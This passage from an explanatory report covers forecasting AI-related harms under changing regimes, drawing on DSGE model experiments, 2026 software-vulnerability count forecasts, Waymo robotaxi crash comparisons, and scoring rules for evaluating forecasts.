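Machine learning is an alternative to specifying people's decisions by hand, since a flexible model can learn complicated patterns from data. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) uses eight simulated economies to test whether such patterns hold under policies absent from the training data. Each economy came from a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a type of structural model common at central banks that calculates how households and firms plan ahead under a given policy. The smallest had 11 variables and the largest, a European Central Bank model, had 230.

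Xu trained five statistical models to predict the economy's next state from its current state and the latest random shocks. The training data came from ordinary conditions under a single policy. Xu then tested the models in ordinary conditions, after shocks five times the usual size, and under a changed policy. For comparison, Xu trained the same models on an equal amount of data that the structural model had generated under many different shocks and policies.

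In one of the simplest economies, the new policy raised government spending and made it more persistent. The errors below are scaled by how much the variables normally move.

| Statistical model | Error under the new policy, ordinary training data | Error under the new policy, varied training data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Simple neural network | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| LSTM, a network with memory | 2.78 | 0.11 |
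| Transformer | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Transformer trained to predict its own next internal state | 2.39 | 0.28 |

In ordinary conditions, the models trained on ordinary data had errors between about 0.004 and 0.08. A forecaster who backtested the transformer under the old policy would have had no warning of an error near 3.

The models' errors depended on how far the new policy moved the economy from its usual conditions. In one simulation, a lower cost of starting a firm raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4, well outside the training data, and errors rose to between 13 and 19. In three other economies, new policies, such as a stronger central bank response to inflation, kept conditions closer to their usual level. Errors there stayed below 0.3 even with ordinary training data, and the varied data helped less and sometimes made predictions worse. This suggests that a relation found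 in past incidents is more likely to hold under a new deployment rule if the rule keeps error rates, users and attacks within the range already seen.

Xu also found that fixed, approximate structure was not enough. A simplified version of the structural model, accurate only near normal conditions, had an error of 0.80 after very large shocks, compared with 0.37 for the simple neural network. Penalising the neural network for violating some of the theory's equations did not help either. The network already satisfied those equations in normal conditions, and the equations did not capture how people's plans for the future affect what they do now. Xu concludes that models should learn structure in a form that data can correct.

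The benchmark favours structural models because they generated all the data and were therefore correct by construction, which cannot be assumed for a real economy or incident record. The varied training data also covered the range of policies in the test, so the statistical models no longer had to extrapolate. Xu did not test equally varied data generated without economic theory, so the improvement may come from the variety rather than the theory. Xu acknowledges these limits.

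A forecaster could still use the method. The insurance model can generate harm rates for hundreds of error rates. A flexible curve fitted to them would predict about 4 harms per 1,000 tasks at an error rate of 0.5%, where the straight line predicted 10. But if the company really has a fixed number of reviewers, the curve will reproduce the model's mistake, and more simulated data will not correct it.

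### Using past surprises instead of a full model

Some economists predict the effect of a new policy by combining measurements of how people responded to past policy changes. These methods are called semi-structural because they need some assumptions about behaviour but not a complete model of it. McKay and Wolf published an influential version in 2023. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (Wang, 2026) and *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) both build on it.

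People respond both to current policy and to what they expect policy to do later, so the forecaster looks for past surprises in each. In this invented example, a regulator inspects companies that use AI agents, and the last two columns show how the number of harmful events changed.

| Event | Extra inspections this quarter | Extra inspections next quarter | Change in harm this quarter | Change in harm next quarter |
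|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspections now | 10 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Announcement of inspections next quarter | 0 | 10 | −2 | −5 |
| New policy: inspections in both quarters, announced now | 10 | 10 | −6 | −6 |

The regulator has never tried the policy in the last row, but that policy's effect is the sum of the first two rows. If the regulator surprised companies in both quarters instead, harm would fall by 4 this quarter and 5 next quarter, because companies would not prepare for the second round.

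The sum is valid if companies respond to policy only through the inspections they face or expect, and if effects are linear, so that twice as many inspections have twice the effect. Kitagawa and Martinalli describe such forecasts as robust to the Lucas critique in a large class of linear models. The past events don't have to be pure examples of each kind. If one event brought 10 extra inspections in both quarters and another brought 10 and then 5, the forecaster could combine them to match any pattern over two quarters. Kitagawa and Martinalli prove a similar result for choosing a policy that the government announces in advance.

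The method needs a lot of data, since each future period requires its own kind of shock. In an application to US interest rates, Kitagawa and Martinalli planned a path of eight quarters but could identify only three kinds of shock, so an announcement determines the expected path only at certain dates. In 2023, Beraja also studied how to predict the effects of new policy rules. Wang notes that this work, like McKay and Wolf's, restricts the form of the model, so it still requires assumptions.

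Assuming that effects are linear is a serious problem when forecasting AI incidents. In the insurance example, a small improvement in the system raises harm when the error rate is near 2% and lowers it when the error rate is near 0.5%. A forecaster who measured the effect of a small improvement at 2% and scaled it up would repeat the mistake of extrapolating in a straight line, and would predict that harm keeps rising as the system improves.

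An older approach uses only unannounced surprises and depends on them being small. Leeper and Zha argued in 2003 that a modest change in policy barely affects people's behaviour, because they see it as normal variation and do not revise their beliefs about the regime. For example, Wang estimates what would have happened if the US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in November 2021 instead of February 2022. Wang warns that such estimates are least credible when they require large, persistent surprises in the same direction, since people would then suspect a new regime. Kitagawa and Martinalli had this problem in their application, where the best path for 2006 and 2007 required large surprises for several quarters in a row.

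Forecasters can judge whether a planned deployment is modest by comparing it with past fluctuations in use. If the number of payments an agent handles each month usually differs from its trend by 5%, a promotion that adds 6% for one month is unlikely to change how fraudsters or staff behave. Multiplying the old harm rate by the number of extra payments should then give a good forecast of the extra harm. A tenfold expansion over a year is far outside that range and does not reverse.

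Many small expansions don't provide evidence about a large one if behaviour changes at a threshold. If an attack on the payment agent cost $500,000 to develop and earned $10 for every firm using the agent, it would be profitable only once more than 50,000 firms used it. Growth from 1,000 firms to 2,000, then to 10,000 and then to 40,000 would produce no attacks, and each step would seem to confirm that fraudsters do not respond to deployment. A forecaster with even a rough estimate of the attack's cost and earnings could anticipate the threshold.

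## Two forecasting problems checked against outcomes

In 2026 the number of newly published software flaws more than doubled, and the central forecasts of the year's total were far too low. By mid-2025 Waymo's robotaxis had driven 13 times as many miles as by late 2023, and they still had about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In both cases conditions changed after someone had published a forecast or an early rate, so the outcomes are a harder test than a backtest.

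### How a software flaw enters the catalogue

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry is a numbered public record of a security flaw in software. Whoever finds the flaw usually reports it to the developer. One of several hundred authorised organisations, called numbering authorities, then gives it a number and publishes a description. Many of them are software companies that number the flaws in their own products. Others catalogue flaws in software that nobody else covers.

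The yearly total can be written as an identity like the one for AI incidents:

**published entries = flaws that exist × share that people find × share of those that a cataloguer publishes**

Better search tools increase the second factor, and a busier cataloguer increases the third, even if software has no more flaws than before. The date of an entry is its publication date, so a flaw that people have known about for years can count towards this year's total. An entry also records only a weakness, which causes harm only if an attacker exploits it.

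### Two different February forecasts

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts the number of entries each year. Its forecast for 2025 missed by 7.48%, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). But the outcome was at the top of the predicted range, and Computer Weekly (2026) reports that this led FIRST to adopt wider, lopsided intervals. In February 2026, FIRST (2026) predicted a median of 59,427 entries for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673.

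The interval looks lopsided, but each end differs from the median by the same factor:

**59,427 / 1.98 ≈ 30,000 and 59,427 × 1.98 ≈ 117,700**

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve, would produce this. If FIRST's forecast has that shape, it gave about a 10% chance of more than 100,000 entries.

A separate monthly projection totaled only 43,757. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, calls this FIRST's February forecast, although FIRST's own announcement gave the much higher median. The projection was easy to exceed, since it was 9% below the 48,150 entries in one public tally for 2025.

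| Month in 2026 | Monthly projection | Published | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3,338 | 4,283 | 28% |
| February | 3,320 | 4,420 | 33% |
| March | 3,651 | 5,930 | 62% |
| April | 3,564 | 5,660 | 59% |
| Total | 13,873 | 20,293 | 46% |

Gamblin also gives an average error of 30.6%, which sounds milder because it divides each miss by the published count instead of the projection.

The count up to April was only 2% above 19,809, a third of FIRST's median of 59,427, so anyone who compared it with the announced forecast would have seen little wrong. Some reports mixed the two comparisons. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives the 46% excess alongside the February median. A reader who applied that excess to the median would have expected about 87,000 entries.

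### The revised forecasts

In May, Gamblin refitted a trend by exponential smoothing, using daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026, and forecast a new total of 65,632. Gamblin warned that the forecast assumed "the current publication regime persists", and thought the total could be lower if the cataloguers who had driven the increase slowed down. In June, FIRST raised its own forecast to about 66,000, as the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026) from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs notes.

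The regime then changed again, in the other direction. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. The refitted trend had predicted 5,499 for August. Google's January count was 18% higher than Gamblin's, so the two sources measure slightly different things, but the August count was still about two thirds above the forecast after scaling for that difference.

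| Forecast of the 2026 total | Made in | First count above it in the reports cited here |
|---|---|---|
| 43,757 (monthly projection) | February | 27 July |
| 59,427 (FIRST's median) | February | September |
| 65,632 (refitted trend) | May | September |
| About 66,000 (FIRST's revision) | June | September |
| 96,000 (experts' projection) | September | Mid-November |
| 117,673 (upper end of FIRST's interval) | February | Not by mid-November |

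The July count of 45,207 comes from The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Greig reports the September count of more than 67,000 and the projection of 96,000. For November, Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives 100,222 on the 13th from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 the next morning from the website CVE.ICU. The refitted trend implied about 56,300 entries by then, so the actual count was at least 73% higher.

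Refitting the model with four months of new data did not make the forecast accurate, because the model used the higher level as its new baseline and extended it almost flat. Lucas's observation that frequent refitting keeps short-term forecasts accurate applies only while the parameters drift slowly. Here the number of entries per month roughly doubled between spring and late summer.

FIRST's wide interval did better. In mid-November both tallies were still barely inside it. The count grew by about 477 a day from 27 July to 14 November, based on the July figure from the US National Vulnerability Database and CVE.ICU's November tally. At that pace, the year would end with about 120,000 entries, or about 123,000 by VulnCheck's tally, both slightly above the interval's upper end of 117,673. A slower December would keep the total inside the interval.

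Even if the interval holds, one year is a weak test of it. The top of the range is almost four times the bottom, so it is of limited use for planning decisions such as how many people to hire. The range was mainly useful for showing that the median could be wrong by a factor of two, which the single figures of 65,632 and 66,000 did not show.

### Backfill, new cataloguers and AI

In May, Gamblin attributed the excess almost entirely to two cataloguers. GitHub had been backfilling, or giving CVE numbers to security advisories that previously had only GitHub's own identifiers. VulnCheck had begun numbering flaws that no other organisation had claimed.

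| Cataloguer | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |

GitHub and VulnCheck together added 4,339 more entries than a year earlier. If the monthly projection assumed that both would repeat their 2025 numbers, this increase accounts for 68% of the 6,420 entries above the projection. The other cataloguers would still have been about 16% above the projection.

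AI accounted for little of the total at that point, as far as anyone could count. Gamblin put the share of AI-discovered entries below 1% and mentioned 40 credited to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Counting bugs instead of entries would have made AI's contribution look much larger. In the Firefox browser, for example, Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in one version and 271 older bugs that it fixed in another. Mozilla published only 176 entries in those four months, so many of the bugs can't have had an entry of their own.

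Other analysts gave AI more weight within days. In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity (2026) linked the increase to AI-assisted discovery after noticing jumps in several suppliers' numbers, including rises of 563% for Chrome and 170% for the server software group Apache. GitHub's increase came from many reporters and projects, which fits both AI-assisted searching and backfilling. The timing complicates both explanations, because Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* places a shift in GitHub's rate around the end of 2025, several months before Anthropic announced its large search programme, Project Glasswing, in April.

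In its June revision, FIRST named both AI-assisted discovery and the growth in VulnCheck's entries. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing", which is an expert's judgement, not a count. VulnCheck had credited only 442 entries to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, though people who find a flaw with AI don't have to say they used it.

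Even so, several company figures support the judgement. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Microsoft had already credited AI for a record in July. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 in July 2025. Backfilling cannot explain these numbers, because the companies were fixing flaws in their own products.

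The severity of the flaws changed too. In May, Gamblin expected fewer than 1% of the new GitHub and VulnCheck entries to need urgent attention. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that large organisations disclosed about 1,300 flaws rated high or critical in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos model. The early explanation was probably right about most of the excess up to April, but it became a poor guide to the rest of the year because a different cause took over.

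A forecaster who had kept a separate count for each cataloguer could have noticed the change sooner. GitHub's numbers should fall back once backfilling is complete. The number of flaws found by AI-assisted search may also fall, but more slowly, because there is only so much code, as the title of Dontje's article says. Suppose existing software contains 1 million flaws that people could find, searchers find 5% of them each year, and new code adds 50,000, so the number found stays at 50,000 a year. If AI doubles the share to 10%, searchers find 100,000 in the first year, 95,000 in the second and about 74,000 in the eighth. The total eventually falls back toward 50,000 because fewer flaws are left, even though the search is still twice as effective. This invented example ignores any further improvement in AI, which would push the total up again.

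The cataloguing system is also changing in response to the volume of reports. Cornelißen writes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, changed their rules in October after a wave of reports. They now handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public and keep the private channel for serious ones. More than 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity. A forecast for 2027 has to allow for many such changes, some of which may reduce the number of reports that become entries.

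### Published flaws and exploited flaws

An insurer or a security team cares mainly about flaws that attackers use. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found evidence of attacks on 495 flaws for the first time. This was 10% more than in the previous six months, while published entries grew by 45%. A forecaster who assumed that exploitation grows in proportion to publication would have overestimated it by about a third:

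**1.45 / 1.10 = 1.32**

Dividing the 495 flaws by the entries published in the same half-year gives 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. This ratio is not the chance that a newly published flaw will be exploited, because the two counts cover mostly different flaws. About 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year before anyone found evidence of an attack. Attackers may also take months or years to use the flaws published in 2026.

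VulnCheck also identified 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Allowing only for chance, 14 cases are compatible with a true rate between about 0.7% and 2.2%. Many of the flaws were also recent, so attackers had had little time to exploit them. The result is evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on AI-discovered flaws, but only weak evidence about what share will eventually be exploited.

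Later counts point to faster growth in exploitation.

| Source | Comparison | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with second half of 2025 | 10% | 45% |
| Google | Monthly average to August 2026 with all of 2025 | 67% | Not given on the same basis |
| CISA's list, as counted by Cisco Talos | Year on year, reported in October | 37% | 105% |

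Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to figures Greig takes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps its own list of flaws with confirmed attacks. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports how that list compares with the number of flaws published. CISA had added 324 flaws by 27 November, against 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

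These lists differ in size because each records a different share of exploited flaws. VulnCheck, which runs decoy systems on the internet, saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoys. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list.

By mid-November, VulnCheck's exploited share was still about 1.4%, which Cornelißen describes as stable. But the total number of flaws was growing rapidly, so the number exploited was too. Cornelißen gives 1,363 exploited flaws for the year so far. If that figure is comparable with the 495 for the first half, the monthly average rose from about 83 in the first half to more than 190 since then. Part of the increase may be first-half exploitation that VulnCheck found evidence of only later. Even so, the summer's reassuring comparison between 10% and 45% no longer holds for the year.

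Publishing a flaw can help attackers. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to locate flaws by comparing old and patched versions of software. If so, faster discovery leads to more fixes but also helps attackers find more flaws to exploit, and the net effect depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes.

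In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, which suggests that attackers have become faster. Some of that fall could come from the growth in publication. When many more flaws are new, a larger share of the exploited ones will be new too, even if attackers take just as long over each flaw. Comparing flaws published in the same month, each followed for the same number of days, would avoid this. On that kind of measure, the first half of 2026 looked steady. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 and 196 in the two previous years' figures.

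### Robotaxi crash rates as the service spread

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with no human driver. Its service started around Phoenix and later spread to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities. Companies must report robotaxi crashes to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so analysts don't have to rely on the incomplete media-based record described earlier.

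In a 2024 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers analysed the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, most of them in Phoenix. The cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80% below the researchers' benchmark of 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below the human benchmark.

The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo also compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Claims are a partly separate check because they depend on who was responsible as well as on whether a crash occurred.

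| Measure | Early miles | Early reduction | Later miles | Later reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | 80% | 96 million | 80% |
| Claims for property damage | 3.8 million | 76% | 25.3 million | 88% |
| Claims for injuries | 3.8 million | 100% | 25.3 million | 92% |

The early figures predicted the later ones well, although they were less precise than they look. A rate of 0.6 over 7.1 million miles corresponds to about four crashes, which is compatible with a true reduction anywhere from roughly 50% to 95%. The 100% reduction in injury claims came from having no claims at all. With the rule of 3/n for events that have never happened, the upper bound on the claim rate was

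**3 / 3.8 million miles ≈ 0.79 per million miles**

The later data contained two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, or 0.08 per million. This rate was well within the bound, but a forecast of zero claims would have been wrong. The later totals include the early miles, but these are only 7% of the miles in the injury-crash comparison and 15% in the claims comparison.

What held was the ratio between robotaxis and human drivers, which is easier to carry from one city to another than the crash rate itself. Human drivers crash much more often per mile in San Francisco than around Phoenix. In an invented example, robotaxis have 80% fewer injury crashes than humans in both of two cities:

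| | Human rate per million miles | Robotaxi rate | Share of robotaxi miles, early | Share of robotaxi miles, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet city | 2 | 0.4 | 75% | 40% |
| Busy city | 5 | 1.0 | 25% | 60% |

As with the court-filing tool, a change in the mix alone raises the overall rate, here from 0.55 to 0.76 per million miles. A forecaster who multiplied each city's human rate by 0.2 would have predicted the rise.

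The pooled results are weaker evidence about the newest cities, which account for few of the miles. Suppose a new city has 2 million miles and the forecaster expects 0.6 injury crashes per million. If the true rate were twice that, a standard test would detect the difference only about 22% of the time. The combined data from Phoenix and San Francisco are therefore better evidence of whether the ratio transfers than the data from Austin's first months.

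### The human benchmark and its critics

Waymo employees wrote most of these studies, and Swiss Re's researchers worked with the company, so critics have asked for more independent analysis. The crash reports are public, but analysts also need mileage by place and time, much of which comes from Waymo.

The benchmark requires several judgements, including how to correct for unreported crashes. Police records miss many human crashes, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the correction divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. If the corrected benchmark is 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, the uncorrected one is 1.9. A robotaxi rate of 0.6 would be about 80% below the corrected benchmark and about 70% below the uncorrected one. The robotaxi rate is lower either way, but the size of the reduction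 depends partly on an estimate from outside the crash data.

The average human driver may also be the wrong comparison, since the average includes drunk drivers and people driving old cars without automatic braking. Swiss Re's study made a second comparison, with people driving recent car models. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims.

Safety is harder to establish for deaths. Researchers at the think tank RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than American drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the 3/n rule. Waymo's 96 million miles to June 2025 were far too few to show this, although its data did show 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

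Those miles also included hardly any public freeway rides, which Waymo began offering in November 2025. Freeway speeds are higher, and crashes there are rarer but often more severe. The record from city streets therefore can't show that the same reduction holds on freeways, even in Phoenix.

### Failures that expansion revealed

Some of Waymo's failures hardly affected its injury rate. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped for children in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. It reported more after an update that Waymo had expected to solve the problem, and in December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars.

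Records of injury crashes omit a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone, however dangerous the pass was. The Austin cases came to light because the district's buses carry cameras. Similar passes may have gone unnoticed in earlier cities, so the cluster in Austin does not prove that the cars behaved worse there. To calculate a rate, an analyst would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, not how many miles they drove.

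A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different problem. It affected about 130,000 customers and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that some waited in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also said it had designed the confirmation procedure for its early deployment and was adapting it to a larger fleet.

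An example with invented numbers shows why a larger fleet matters. Suppose each car asks for help once every five minutes during a power cut, and the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute.

| Cars on the road | Requests per minute | Unanswered requests after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 500 | 100 | up to 800 |

The number of requests per car is the same in every row. Growth from 10 cars to 100 causes no delays, which would seem to confirm that the procedure works at any scale. The real backlog would be somewhat smaller than 800, because a waiting car cannot reach another dark signal. The threshold for delays resembles the one for attacks on payment agents, except that limited staff are enough to cause it, without an attacker responding to the fleet's growth.

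Shared software can also cause similar failures close together. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same truck. Both crashes were minor. Both cars had misjudged how the truck would move, and Waymo recalled the software. Two human drivers would be less likely to make the same unusual mistake within minutes. A forecast interval calculated as if crashes were independent will be too narrow for this type of failure.

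### Why one relation held better than the other

The flaw forecasts left out the most important input to the count, which was how much effort people put into searching. Thousands of researchers and companies could adopt better AI tools within weeks without coordinating with FIRST or the cataloguers. Forecasting the number of flaws found per hour of searching might also have failed, since AI made each hour more productive. But a forecaster who tracked search tools and each cataloguer's plans would have had a reason to widen the range before the total changed.

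The robotaxi comparison removed two large sources of change. Dividing crashes by miles accounted for growth in use, and comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same places accounted for much of the difference between cities. A forecast of Waymo's yearly crash total, made without an estimate of future mileage, could have failed as badly as the forecast for software flaws.

One company, Waymo, also controlled most of what could have changed the ratio. It chose when to enter a city, which roads to use and when to release new software, and it could suspend the service if something went wrong. It had strong reasons to keep serious crashes rare, because regulators could stop its expansion. No one has comparable control over software flaws. Waymo's ratio therefore stayed stable partly because the company adapted, and it may not remain stable if competition leads Waymo to expand faster or spend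 less on safety.

Choosing Waymo as the example also relies on hindsight. In 2022, a forecaster might as well have studied Cruise, which was expanding in San Francisco and suspended operations in 2023. A forecast for robotaxis in general has to include companies like Cruise, so its range should be wider than that of a forecast based only on Waymo, which kept growing.

Even Waymo's early crash rate could forecast only crashes like those already in the data. Predicting the school bus and power-cut failures required other evidence, such as tests of rare traffic situations and the number of requests that remote staff could answer at once. Waymo could have measured the staff's capacity before it enlarged the fleet.

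## Choosing, reporting and revising a forecast

The right method depends on the forecast's purpose. Recent incident totals may be enough for staffing a reporting desk next quarter, but not for planning a much larger deployment.

### Matching the method to the question

Mengesha and colleagues recommend writing every question in the same form, which names who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. For payment agents, it might read: "Among companies that let AI agents pay invoices, how many payments go to fraudsters each quarter?" The forecaster can then work down this list and stop at the first case that fits:

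1. The question is about the recorded count over the next few months, and no launch, law or change in record-keeping is due. Extend the trend.
2. The question is about harm, and use will grow among the same kinds of users under the same conditions. Multiply a corrected harm rate by the expected exposure.
3. A new rule or a much larger deployment will change people's decisions, but the forecaster can defend some parameters as fixed. Build a model of the causes.
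4. The forecaster cannot defend any parameter as fixed. Write scenarios.

| Method | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | It needs only dated counts, and the outcome is soon known | It misses a change of regime and does not measure harm |
| Corrected rate | It separates growth in use from growth in danger | It needs exposure data and an estimate of the recording share |
| Model of causes | It can cover rules and scales that nobody has tried | It takes much more work, and a wrong assumption about behaviour can make it worse than a trend |
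| Scenarios | They show what would have to happen for each outcome | They leave the reader to guess how likely each one is |

Forecasting from a corrected rate still requires a judgement about how that rate will change. Recorded incidents per unit of use fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level by 2025, according to the combined index of Trout and colleagues, or to between 11.2% and 30.9% if one dataset is left out. If use grows fourfold in the next year and the rate stays at its 2025 level, recorded incidents also grow fourfold. If the rate keeps falling at the same pace, the same growth in use leads to a 1.8-fold increase in incidents, with a range of 1.3 to 2.2.

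Treating the estimated parameters of a causal model as exact is risky. Kitagawa and Martinalli simulated a central bank that did this when setting interest rates. Its typical loss, compared with the best possible policy, was almost eight times that of a bank that allowed for the uncertainty. When the bank announced its policy in advance, the loss was about three times as large.

The Bank of England has recently moved towards using scenarios. Since 1997 it had published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show a range of outcomes that widens over time. In a 2024 review, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, advised the Bank to retire the charts and use more scenarios, as Aikman and Barwell (2026) recount in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*. In April 2026 a conflict in the Middle East made energy prices very hard to predict, and the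 Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios. Taylor notes in *Central reservations*, a speech at the Bank, that the report contained no central forecast. But the Bank's *Making scenarios add up* warns that readers can't easily judge how extreme a scenario is without a sense of the overall risks, and recommends using probability distributions alongside scenarios.

### Reporting doubt about the regime

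Suppose the trend gives 600 incidents next year, a changed regime would give 1,500, and the forecaster puts the chance of a change at 30%. The mean is

**0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 1,500 = 870**

A count near 870 is unlikely in either regime. If the 90% range is 500 to 700 in the old regime and 1,200 to 1,800 in the new one, the count has only about a 5% chance of falling between 700 and 1,200. A single 90% interval for the whole forecast would run from about 510 to 1,680, which is correct but doesn't show how unlikely the middle values are.

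An insurer that pays a fixed sum per incident can still use the mean to set a premium. But a regulator who hires staff for 870 reports will probably have too many people or far too few. The forecast should therefore give both cases, each with its own range, and the probability of a change. FIRST's wide interval for software flaws covered a possible doubling but did not indicate what might cause it.

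To arrive at a figure such as 30%, the forecaster can take these steps:

1. Define the change so that anyone can later check whether it happened, for instance "thefts per million payments more than double by December".
2. Look for similar cases. If the harm rate doubled after 3 of 10 comparable launches, 30% is a reasonable start, although a sample that small is compatible with anything from about 7% to 65%.
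3. Ask several experts for their own probabilities before they hear each other's, then let them compare reasons and revise.
4. Ask separately how many incidents to expect if the change happens, so that a frightening number doesn't influence the probability.

The probability also needs a time limit. A 30% chance each year means a 66% chance over three years. Abraham and colleagues propose reporting a table of the chances that a type of incident will move from one phase to another. In their made-up example, a rare type has a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of expanding rapidly. Their own models could not judge the current phase reliably, so they want expert panels to judge it with the help of models.

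When the doubt comes from poor measurement rather than a possible change, Mengesha and colleagues give each estimate an uncertainty factor. An estimate of 4 million conversations with a factor of 2 has a 95% range of 2 to 8 million. They draw values from these ranges many times and count how often the harm rate rises or falls, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. This procedure produced their 59% probability of a falling rate for chatbots and self-harm.

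### Scoring the forecast afterwards

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on disease forecasting, explains that a forecaster is overconfident if their 80% intervals contain the outcome less than 80% of the time, and underconfident if they contain it more often. Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster could reach 90% coverage over ten forecasts by giving a range of zero to a billion for nine of them and an extremely narrow range for the tenth.

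A proper scoring rule prevents this, because forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe one for intervals. For a 90% interval it is

**score = width of interval + 20 × distance by which the outcome misses it**

Lower scores are better. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss, so a 50% interval would use 4. In the example with two regimes, the scores are:

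| Forecast | Outcome is 600 | Outcome is 1,500 | Expected, with a 30% chance of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 700 | 200 | 16,200 | 5,000 |
| 510 to 1,680 | 1,170 | 1,170 | 1,170 |

The narrow forecast scores better 70% of the time, so a single year's result could easily reward the forecaster who ignored the possible change.

The 30% forecast can be scored separately. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the change happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes 30% and reports it expects a penalty of 0.21. Reporting 10% or 50% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.25.

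Proper scoring rules can rank the same two forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 deaths with a narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, ranks the first higher because its wider spread gives 190 more probability. A score that combines several intervals ranks the second higher because it came closer to 190. A hospital planning beds would probably prefer the second forecast too. Forecasters should choose the rule before they know the outcome and average scores separately for short and long horizons, since the larger errors of long-range forecasts can dominate a combined average.

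### Signs that a forecast needs revising

If a forecast is sound, each month's count has an even chance of being above the predicted median. The chance that five given months are all above it is 1 in 32. But someone who checks every month for five years has about a 60% chance of seeing five in a row above it, even if the forecast is sound.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold and Henzi, 2021) avoids this problem with e-values, which work like a bet against the forecast. In a simple version, the forecaster starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each month above the forecast median and by 0.5 after each month below. If the forecast is sound, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Eight consecutive months above the median would raise it to 25.6, which should trigger a revision. This guarantee applies to forecasts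 made one period ahead. Forecasts with longer horizons overlap, so the method needs a correction.

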